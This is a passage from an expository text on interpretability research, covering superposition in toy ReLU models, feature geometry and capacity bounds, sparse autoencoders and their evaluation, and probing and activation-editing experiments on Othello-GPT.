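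If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If both are present, with values 0.7 and 0.3, the model stores 0.4 and outputs 0.4 and 0, so each output is wrong by 0.3, the smaller value. The squared errors always add up to twice the square of the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, and both features are present with probability $p^2$, so the expected loss is

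$$p^2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always output the mean of the other, $p/2$. The loss is then the variance of the dropped feature. Its mean square is $p/3$, so this comes to $p/3 - p^2/4$. Superposition wins if

$$\frac{p^2}{3} < \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \quad \text{that is, if } p < \frac{4}{7}.$$

If the second feature is $r \le 1$ times as important as the first, the same comparison gives $p < 4r/(2+5r)$. A feature one tenth as important is worth storing this way only if $p$ is below 0.16.

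Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training models with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of a feature being present from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the results of the rest. In the three regions of the resulting phase diagram, the model either does not store the second feature, stores both features in superposition, or uses its only dimension for the second feature. The borders are mostly sharp. Elhage and colleagues explain that the loss changes smoothly up to the point where the losses of the candidate solutions cross, and there the best solution changes abruptly. Models with three features and two dimensions gave a similar picture.

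In a comment printed with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. He found another solution that occurs when both features are common and important. Both weights are close to $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the model outputs the average of the two features for each of them. When the features are equally important, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as when a model drops one feature and outputs its mean, but this solution needs no bias.

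The threshold depends on how the values are distributed. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same case with features that are either 0 or 1. Superposition then gives a loss of $2p^2$, while dropping a feature and outputting 0 gives a loss of $p$, so superposition has the lower loss when $p < 1/2$. Outputting the feature's mean instead of 0 would lower the threshold to 1/3.

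In their example, the best linear readout of $x_1$ from $h = x_1 - x_2$ explains only half of the variance of $x_1$, however rare the features are, because $x_2$ always contributes half of the variance of $h$. The ReLU readout explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which is 89% at $p = 0.1$ and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that a network stores along a direction and could read almost perfectly with one ReLU.

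### Pentagons and other shapes

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. With $\hat{W}_i$ for $W_i$ rescaled to length 1, the dimensionality of feature $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{W_i \cdot W_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (W_j \cdot \hat{W}_i)^2}.$$

The numerator is the squared length of $W_i$. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including $W_i$ itself, onto the direction of $W_i$. A feature perpendicular to all others has dimensionality 1, and a feature in an antipodal pair has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$.

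In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more at 144 degrees. The cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, so

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(-0.809)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.19 + 1.31} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

Five features that each take up 2/5 of a dimension fill exactly the two dimensions available. According to Shi and colleagues, Adam Scherlis and colleagues proved that these fractions can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

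The experiment on shapes used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. The dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions rather than varying smoothly, and each fraction matched a regular arrangement: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions. Antipodal pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity.

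These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons settle on a sphere when they repel one another. If all directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising $L_1$ is a similar problem, because it only involves reducing the interference between points on a sphere. The large models also split their features into small groups in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair along the perpendicular axis, which uses $3 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/2 = 3$ dimensions. Features in different groups never interfere, which makes it less likely that several interfering features are present at once.

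When features differ, the shape they form distorts and then switches to a different one. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon and made one rarer, and the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution became two antipodal pairs that left out the rare feature. Gradient descent often converged to the worse of the two shapes, so they had to train each model several times.

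### Features that occur together

In the two-feature example, all the errors came from inputs with both features present, so features that never occur together can share a dimension without causing errors. In the toy models, such features took opposite directions. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues put three such pairs into two dimensions, the members of each pair took adjacent directions. If the features were also common, the pairs merged, and the model stored only the sum of each pair's two features. No pairs merged when features were present less than about 5% of the time, and all three merged above about 25%.

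In a larger model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring features, the features within each set were almost perpendicular. If language models do the same, the features active in one narrow kind of text may interfere very little with one another, even though the model as a whole uses superposition.

Real text has richer correlations than these pairs. Prieto and colleagues trained the same ReLU autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. They found that interference can help reconstruction as well as harm it. If two features always have equal values and are stored in one dimension with $W = [1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2}]$, the output for each is $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. This equals the feature's true value, and half of it is interference from the other feature. In the Wikipedia model, "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas" in this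 way.

Using correlations between features also takes smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights add up to about the number of features. With correlations, they add up to only about $m$. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours using the correlations. In the Wikipedia model, words with related meanings formed clusters with only 200 dimensions. The clusters became weaker at 800 dimensions, and adding weight decay brought them back. The polygons in the original toy models therefore seem to result partly from using independent features, and clusters are closer to what researchers see in language models.

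The help from features that usually occur together disappears when words appear in unusual combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a model has to recover both features even though they don't usually occur together.

### Computing without separating the features

So far the models only store features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute something new from features that share neurons, using the absolute value as the target. The inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the model is

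$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_2 h + b).$$

The obvious way to compute a feature's absolute value takes two neurons, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and a model with three features and six neurons learned this method. Other models had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features by this method. When features were common, each neuron was used for one feature. When each feature was present 1% of the time, some neurons were used for one feature and others for many, and at 0.1% every neuron was used for many.

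In one of these models, two features share a neuron, which may have input weights 2 and −½ for them and output weights ½ and 2. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the neuron's value is 2. It adds ½ × 2 = 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 2 × 2 = 4 to the second, which should be 0. If instead $x_2 = -1$ and $x_1 = 0$, the neuron adds the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference is therefore in the second output, and another neuron cancels it by pushing that output far below zero whenever $x_1$ is positive. The final ReLU turns the negative result into 0.

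Later work suggests that computing features takes many more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about features of the form "both A and B". If only a few features are active at once, storing $N$ of them takes a number of dimensions proportional to $\log N$. But an architecture of fixed depth and limited precision that can compute any list of $N$ such features needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{N \log N}$. For a million features, ignoring constants, that is about 14 dimensions for storage and 3,700 for computation. A network specialised for one list may need less width.

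Other effects can also be mistaken for computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features, and the network did better than it would have by computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2026 reanalysis by Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's design had mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the unmixed target. With squared error, the network computed half of the features and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network computed all of the features approximately, with 5 to 7 neurons for each. So whether training leads to computation in superposition can depend on the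 loss function as well as on sparsity.

### How many features fit

The exponential number of almost perpendicular directions is not the number of features a network can use, because several features are usually present at once. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from a few measurements, gives a better estimate. If at most $k$ of $n$ entries are nonzero, reliable recovery takes on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ measurements. In the toy model, about $pn$ features are present on a typical input, so Elhage and colleagues obtain

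$$m \gtrsim n\,p \log(1/p)$$

up to a constant. At a fixed sparsity, the number of features can thus grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, but sparser features pack more densely. Ignoring the constant, there is room for about 22 features per dimension at $p = 0.01$ and 145 at $p = 0.001$.

Compressed sensing recovers the list of active features by solving an optimisation problem, whereas a neuron takes only one weighted sum of its input. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) that a network needs nearly $k^2$ dimensions, times a logarithmic factor, if a single linear map must recover every combination of up to $k$ active features within a fixed error. For a fixed $k$, the number of available features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the main limit is how many are active together.

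Vompa shows that the requirement is much weaker if the readout only has to work for most inputs. Suppose the feature directions are random and $k$ particular features are active, with values between −1 and 1. Without noise, the error on every one of the $n$ features stays below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For 100,000 features, 20 of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 2,700 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 in the LLaMA-2 model from the previous section.

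The difference between $k$ and $k^2$ comes from how interference adds up. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. In the worst case, all $k$ overlaps have the same sign and add up to $k/\sqrt{m}$, so keeping the total small requires $m$ to grow with $k^2$. Usually the signs are mixed and the overlaps mostly cancel, so the total is about $\sqrt{k/m}$ and $m$ only needs to grow with $k$.

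Vompa's proof assumes that the directions are random and independent of which features are active, and the main simulations also use random directions. The clusters of related words in the Wikipedia model suggest that a trained network may violate this assumption. Its interference could then be worse than with random directions, or better where correlations make the interference constructive.

For some inputs, no readout can recover the active features. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a single active feature can be recovered exactly, because all the interference is negative. But if all three are active with equal values, their contributions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore depends on such inputs being rare.

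### From toy models to real networks

Three outside groups reproduced the paper's basic results from a draft, writing their own code, and the paper prints their comments. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research also reproduced the plot of shapes for equal features and the phase diagrams, which looked quite different with other activation functions. McGrath reproduced the phase diagrams too, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the clustering of dimensionalities. Wu and Mossing also confirmed that individual features jump between the clustered values during training, with sudden drops in the loss. The toy results are therefore solid, but the replications could not show whether large networks behave the same way.

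Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, where some neurons would respond to one feature and others to several. They were less sure about a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. In the toy models, vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker could add up many small overlaps between features. They were much more doubtful that the geometry and the jumps during training would carry over, and wrote that the shapes seem "too elegant to be true".

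Their evidence from real networks was indirect. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have more neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, which fits the theory if later layers detect rarer features. But this was already known, and such neurons can have other causes. They also appear when a network stores features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initialisation led several features to share a neuron even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

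A study by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) comes closer to a direct test. In the early layers of language models, individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of the same tokens. Superposition predicts this pattern, but the study did not test whether the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

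### Sparse autoencoders

If a language model uses superposition, its feature directions have to be found without a list of its features. A sparse autoencoder does roughly the reverse of the toy model. It expands an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which few entries are nonzero, and then reconstructs the activation:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c.$$

Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of $z$, which keeps most of them at zero. Each column of $D$ is a candidate feature direction. Researchers call the entries of $z$ latents rather than features because they may not match the model's own features.

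In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on a small language model and found many latents that people could interpret. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and found many directions, including some for specific landmarks. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active.

Researchers have partly fixed the technical problems that have come up since then. The size penalty makes the latents' values too small, so later designs either separate the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its value or keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. Many latents also never activate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of the latents in very large autoencoders were "dead" in this way, and changes to the training reduced the share to 7% in an autoencoder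 with 16 million latents.

Training an autoencoder for sparsity causes other problems. Using one latent for a combination of two properties is sparser than using two, so a general latent may stay inactive in cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might be inactive on *snake* because the latent for *snake* already includes that direction. Researchers call this absorption. An autoencoder may also split one general concept into several narrow latents. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained nested autoencoders, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. On a test with first letters in Google's Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

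Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. They also report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions could barely move from their random starting values. This seems the most serious criticism, because it suggests that those evaluations hardly test whether an autoencoder has found real features. Researchers also choose the number of latents in advance, so it is not a count of features.

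Tests against known properties are more informative. Makelov and colleagues (2025) built a reference set of directions by hand for one task in GPT-2 small, in which the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They tested whether the directions preserved the model's behaviour on the task and whether editing them changed it as expected. Autoencoders trained on text from the task came close to the reference, but those trained on general text did worse on every test. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the general autoencoders took more compute to train and received less tuning.

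Vompa argues that standard autoencoders also have a more basic limit, because they compute each latent with one weighted sum and a ReLU. The limits on linear readout should therefore apply to them, while a transformer has several layers and could use features packed too densely for such a readout. The nearly $k^2$ limit applies when the readout must work for every combination of active features, positive or negative. It is consistent with the two-feature example, where a single ReLU greatly improved the readout on average over sparse inputs with no negative values. Vompa proposes an autoencoder that repeatedly compares its reconstruction with the activation and corrects the latents.

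## The first Othello experiment: a board that only nonlinear probes could read

Probes are easiest to check when researchers know exactly what a network ought to represent. Board games make this possible because the list of moves determines the position, which in turn determines the legal moves. In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. It mostly predicted legal moves, so it seemed to be tracking the board, but they didn't examine how. Li and colleagues studied that question using a simpler game, Othello.

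They wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence learns more than "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process that generated the data. For example, such a network might learn that corner tiles tend to be played late in the game without representing a board at all.

### The rules, and why the board is hard to compute

Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. In the layout used here, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require a player to place a disc so that a straight line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns over all the discs trapped this way,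 in every direction. A player who has no such move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

Suppose a game opens with E3, D3, C4. Black's disc on E3 traps the white disc on E4 against E5 and turns it black. White's disc on D3 traps D4 against D5 and turns it white. Black's disc on C4 then traps D4 against E4 and turns it black again. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, even though D4 does not appear in the list of moves.

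Whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the moves, since it depends only on whether the tile has been played. The colour of its disc is not a linear function of the moves, as four short games show. In each game, black opens with E3 or F4, white answers with D3, and black then plays C5 or C6. D4 ends up black only after E3 and C5, because those two discs trap it on a diagonal. Replacing F4 with E3 therefore changes D4's colour when black goes on to play C5, but not when black plays C6. A weighted sum can't reproduce this, because it gives each move a fixed contribution regardless of the other moves. A threshold on the sum could still sort these four games correctly, but in a full game a disc may change colour many times, and each change depends on the colours along a whole line at that moment.

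### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues trained two main versions of Othello-GPT. For one, they collected 140,526 championship games from two websites and set a fifth of them aside for validation. For the other, they generated 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and about 3.8 million more for validation.

The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and its activation vectors have 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile except the four that hold discs when the game begins. All the weights, including each token's vector, start random. Nothing in the setup indicates that B4 is next to C4, that there are two players, or that discs change colour.

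The synthetic games contain no strategy to learn. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes each move as a uniformly random choice among the legal moves. The best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability and all other moves zero, so a model only needs to know which moves are legal.

At every step of the validation games, the researchers checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal. The network trained on synthetic games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the one trained on championship games 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%. The synthetic version may have done better than the championship version partly because it had about 180 times as many training games.

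Othello has roughly $10^{58}$ possible games (Takizawa, 2023, *Othello is Solved*), of which 20 million is a negligible share, so the network could not have memorised them. Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. Black has four possible opening moves, and they trained a network on 20 million games that never opened with one of them, C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, although it had never seen any of the test sequences. Some of the test boards may have come up in training, because different sequences can lead to the same board, but the network receives only the moves.

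### Black, white or empty

To look for the board inside the network, the researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 64 tiles. Each probe takes the activation vector after the latest move and classifies its tile as black, white or empty. They held out a fifth of the data to test the probes. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

They fitted linear probes and two-layer probes, which have one hidden layer. The table gives the range of error rates across the model's eight layers.

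| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

For the synthetic version, the best linear probes got about 13 of the 64 tiles wrong on an average board, and the best two-layer probes got about one wrong. The differences are not due to chance, because no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 percentage points when the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

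A rough calculation suggests that the linear probes recovered hardly anything about colour. About 47% of the tiles hold a disc, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colours of the rest at random would get about 23.5% of all tiles wrong. The best linear probes did only three percentage points better. They may have been detecting little more than which tiles were occupied, which is already a linear function of the moves.

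On the untrained network, the two-layer probes did only slightly better than the linear ones. So the two-layer probes can't compute the board from an untrained network's activations, and their success on the trained network must depend on something training added.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes another baseline for probes, the "floor", which is how well a chosen set of simple facts about the input predicts the property being probed. The coin-toss calculation gives the floor when the only fact used is whether a square is occupied. A stricter floor would also use which player placed each disc, because a disc keeps its original colour until a player flips it.

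The two-layer probes' error fell from layer to layer, reaching 1.7% at the seventh, then rose to 4.6% at the last. This may be because the network computes the board state gradually and uses its last layer mostly to predict the next move. Probes with more hidden units also did better. Those with a moderate number were most accurate on tiles that had been in their current state for some time, but not too long. Li and colleagues infer that the network takes a while to register a change and later loses some of the information.

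They also compared the probes' weights with the layout of the board. They plotted the weight vectors of all 64 tiles' probes in three dimensions and joined those of neighbouring tiles. For the trained network, the plot looked like a grid draped over a ball. The untrained network produced a jumbled version of the grid, so training only partly explains the shape.

Because the two-layer probes did much better than the linear ones, the paper concludes that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This inference assumes that black, white and empty are the right properties to look for. Until the reanalysis by Nanda and colleagues, the result looked like a serious counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

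### Editing the board by gradient descent

Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, compares the network to a crow that listens to Othello games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. The seeds on its windowsill are laid out in a pattern that matches the board. To test whether the crow uses the seeds, one could rearrange them and see if its next call is legal on the new board.

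The equivalent for Othello-GPT is to change an activation so that the probe outputs a different board. After the moves E3 and D3, black can legally play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If the disc on E4 were white instead of black, only C3 and C5 would be legal. If the network uses what the probe detects, then making E4 white in the activations should remove the other three moves from its predictions.

Training a probe means adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The intervention keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the activation $x$ instead, treating the altered board $B'$ as the correct answer:

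$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The full procedure is:

1. Run the network on a partial game up to a chosen starting layer.
2. Take the activation at the latest move and repeat the update until the probe reports the new state of the chosen tile.
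3. Put the edited activation back and run the next layer.
4. Edit that layer's output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Read off the predicted moves.

The gradient also shows how this differs from adding a fixed vector. Let $p$ be the probe's three probabilities for the tile and $t$ the target, with a 1 for the desired state and 0 for the other two. For a linear probe $\text{softmax}(Wx)$ and a two-layer probe $\text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$, the gradients are

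$$W^\top (p - t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_2^\top M(x)\, W_1^\top (p - t),$$

where $M(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active and a 0 for each that isn't. With a linear probe, every step is a combination of the same three vectors, whatever the game. With a two-layer probe, $M(x)$ depends on the activation, so turning D4 black may take a different direction in each position. A successful edit of this kind doesn't provide a single direction for "D4 is black".

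The edit has to be repeated at later layers because it changes only the activation at the latest move, and attention heads in those layers copy information about the original board from earlier moves. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe's output had returned to the original colour. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the change persisted.

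The choice of starting layer is a compromise. The early layers don't yet represent the board reliably, so edits there can do damage. If the edits start too late, the new board shows up in the probe's output, but too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves. In the main experiment, the best results came from editing the last five layers, starting at layer 4.

### Results on possible and impossible boards

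Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 cases, each consisting of a partial game, a tile and a new state for that tile. The altered board was one that legal play could produce in half of the cases and an impossible one in the rest, for example because the discs formed two disconnected blocks. The impossible boards are the stricter test because no game in the training data could have led to one, so the network can't have learned which moves usually follow.

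If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the score compares them with the network's $N$ most probable moves. It counts each illegal move on the network's list and each legal move missing from it as an error. This test is stricter than the earlier one, which required only the most probable move to be legal.

| Altered boards | No intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 errors | 0.12 errors |
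| Unreachable | 2.59 errors | 0.06 errors |

The two lists have the same length, so each wrong move on the network's list means that a legal one is missing, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the predictions were exactly right in at least 94% of the reachable cases and, by the same reasoning, at least 97% of the unreachable ones. Two other measures gave similar results, including one that compares the predicted probabilities with an equal split among the legal moves.

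Nanda was sceptical of the method because gradient descent can push an activation far from anything the network normally produces. But an edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to yield the exact list of legal moves for a board the researchers had chosen. The poor results from editing only the deepest layers also suggest that the edits change something the later layers use to compute those moves, rather than simply pushing the final scores towards them. Nanda likewise considers the intervention very strong evidence that the probe found something real and that the network uses it.

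An edit could also change the other 63 tiles by accident. In runs that started at layer 5, the researchers added a penalty for this. The average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its strength, so the penalty didn't clearly help.

### Latent saliency maps

The same edits can show which tiles a particular prediction depends on. Let $p_0$ be the probability of the predicted move before any edit and $p_s$ its probability after flipping the disc on tile $s$. The saliency of that tile is

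$$S_s = p_0 - p_s,$$

so a tile scores highly if flipping its disc makes the move much less likely. Colouring every tile by its score gives what Li and colleagues call a latent saliency map. "Latent" refers to the activations, since ordinary saliency maps show which parts of the input matter, and here the input is only a list of moves.

For the network trained on synthetic games, the high scores fell almost entirely on the tiles that made the move legal. For C4 in the example above, these should be D4, the white disc that black would trap, and E4, the black disc at the other end of the line. For the network trained on championship games, many other tiles also had high scores. We would expect this if that network also predicts which legal moves an expert would choose, since good moves depend on the whole board.

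The saliency maps show which single-disc changes would make a move less likely, so they can miss discs that matter only in combination. If a move traps several discs in one line, only the disc next to the new one gets a high saliency, because the move would stay legal if any of the others changed colour. A move that traps discs along two lines also stays legal if one line is broken. After E3 and D3, for example, C5 traps both D5 and D4. D4 would have little saliency for C5, even though playing C5 turns it over.

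### Reading the board or computing it

The probes and interventions together show that Othello-GPT's activations contain information about the board and that the network uses it to predict moves, but not how that information is encoded. The network may have computed each tile's colour and stored it in a form that a probe needs a hidden layer to read. Or it may have stored simpler properties along directions, which the probe's hidden layer then combined into black and white. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same caution about the experiment.

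Neither the untrained control nor the interventions can show whether the network stores a disc's colour nonlinearly or the probe computes it from two simpler properties. The control shows that the probe can't do all the computation itself, but the probe could still do the last step. If it does, the gradient used in an intervention passes back through that step and changes the two properties. The network's later layers use those properties, so they would predict the right moves for the altered board, just as they would if the colour were stored nonlinearly.

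Nanda expected simpler linear features to be the explanation, but took the successful interventions as moderate evidence against this idea. According to Nanda, Chris Olah predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper, thought the network had learned a truly nonlinear one.

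## The second Othello analysis: the board is linear in "mine" and "yours"

In March 2023, Nanda settled the disagreement between Olah and Wattenberg with about 20 hours of experiments on the version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games. The experiments supported Olah, who had predicted on record that the network had an underlying linear representation. For each tile, the network has a direction that separates the discs of the player who moves next from the opponent's discs, whichever colour that player has. Nanda and colleagues, including Wattenberg, presented a more thorough study at a workshop in December 2023.

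### A neuron that switched colours

Nanda started by comparing two versions of a game, rather than by trying out different labels for the discs. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, so that one tile, which he labels C0, was legal in only one version. He then copied the activations of individual neurons from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, to see which would restore the network's score for C0. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of the difference by itself.

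To find out what this neuron responds to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 1% of moves where the neuron was most active. In some of these positions, D1 held a black disc and E2 a white one, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a game, the neuron was active only on alternate moves, but these were Black's turns in some games and White's in others. When he reversed all the colours on every other move, D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 always held a disc of the player to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie next to each other on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, a disc placed there traps the opponent's disc on D1. The neuron seems to detect one of the patterns that make C0 a legal move.

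This description is incomplete. Nearly all of the neuron's high activations came from positions with the pattern, but some positions with the pattern gave negative activations.

Nanda guessed that linear probes might fail because the players take turns. He tested this with one probe for positions where Black moves next and another for positions where White does, keeping the labels black, white and empty. Each probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own half of the positions. The white-to-black direction in one probe was nearly the negative of that in the other, and a probe with its black and white outputs swapped also worked fairly well on the other half, though less well in the corners. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of every game, which made the task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' version.

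### Why a linear probe can't find black and white

Let $s = 1$ if Black moves next and $s = -1$ if White does. For a tile that holds a disc, let $r = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $r = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. If we write black as 1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is the product

$$c = s \cdot r.$$

Suppose that the network stores $s$ and $r$ along two directions. A linear probe for colour would then need weights such that $w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 r$ is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black if $s$ and $r$ are both 1 or both −1, which requires

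$$w_0 + w_1 + w_2 > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_0 - w_1 - w_2 > 0.$$

Adding these gives $w_0 > 0$. A disc is white if $s$ and $r$ differ, which requires

$$w_0 + w_1 - w_2 < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_0 - w_1 + w_2 < 0.$$

Adding these gives $w_0 < 0$, so no such weights exist.

A probe with a hidden layer needs only two units to compute the product:

$$s \cdot r = \text{ReLU}(s + r) + \text{ReLU}(-s - r) - 1.$$

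If $s$ and $r$ are equal, one of the ReLUs gives 2 and the total is 1. If they differ, both ReLUs give 0 and the total is −1. Nanda suspects that the two-layer probes of Li and colleagues learned something like this, though he didn't examine the probes' internals to check. He describes it as an XOR, which is the "exactly one of the two" example from the first section.

The same problem appears in the activations. Let $u$ be the direction for "mine" on some tile, and suppose that a black disc stays on that tile for several moves. The disc contributes $+u$ to the activation on Black's turns and $-u$ on White's turns until someone flips it. Across a whole game, both black and white discs therefore appear on both sides of zero along $u$. A probe fitted to all the positions can't use this direction to tell black from white, although a probe fitted only to Black's turns, or only to White's, could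 easily do so. Nanda calls the black and white labels "a pathological example for linear probes".

### Accuracy layer by layer

Nanda and colleagues trained a single set of linear probes on all positions, this time with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". They had 3.5 million games available for training, but the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples. They then tested the probes on 1,000 other games. The table gives the percentage of tiles each probe classified correctly.

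| Activation | Linear, mine/yours/empty | Linear, black/white/empty | Two-layer, black/white/empty | Linear, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 90.9 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 37 |
| $x^1$ | 94.8 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 35.1 |
| $x^2$ | 97.2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 33.9 |
| $x^3$ | 98.3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 35.5 |
| $x^4$ | 99 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 34.8 |
| $x^5$ | 99.4 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 34.7 |
| $x^6$ | 99.6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 34.4 |
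| $x^7$ | 99.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 34.5 |

At its best, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" gets about one tile wrong in every four boards, while the linear probe for black and white gets 16 wrong per board. The "mine" and "yours" probe is also more accurate than the two-layer probe at every layer of the model, which makes sense if the two-layer probe has to find the two directions and also learn the product of $s$ and $r$ from examples.

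The black/white probe's score of 75% is close to the 76.5% that the rough calculation in the previous section gives for a probe that recognises every empty tile and guesses the colours of the discs. Its score barely changes from $x^1$ onwards, while the other two probes keep improving, so a linear probe for black and white cannot detect what the later layers add about the board.

The baseline from the untrained network is not very informative, because a probe that always answered "empty" would score higher. A better baseline in the paper picks the most common state of each tile at each point in the game and scores 61.8%. Garg uses a stricter one, a classifier that is given the player who placed each disc but no information about flips. It reaches 80% for black and white, more than the linear probe for those labels, and 81% for "mine" and "yours", so the new labels are hardly any easier to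 predict from simple facts about the game. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" still reaches 99% in Garg's test and closes 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. Most of that gap consists of discs that have changed owner, so the network must have computed the effects of the flips before the probe reads them.

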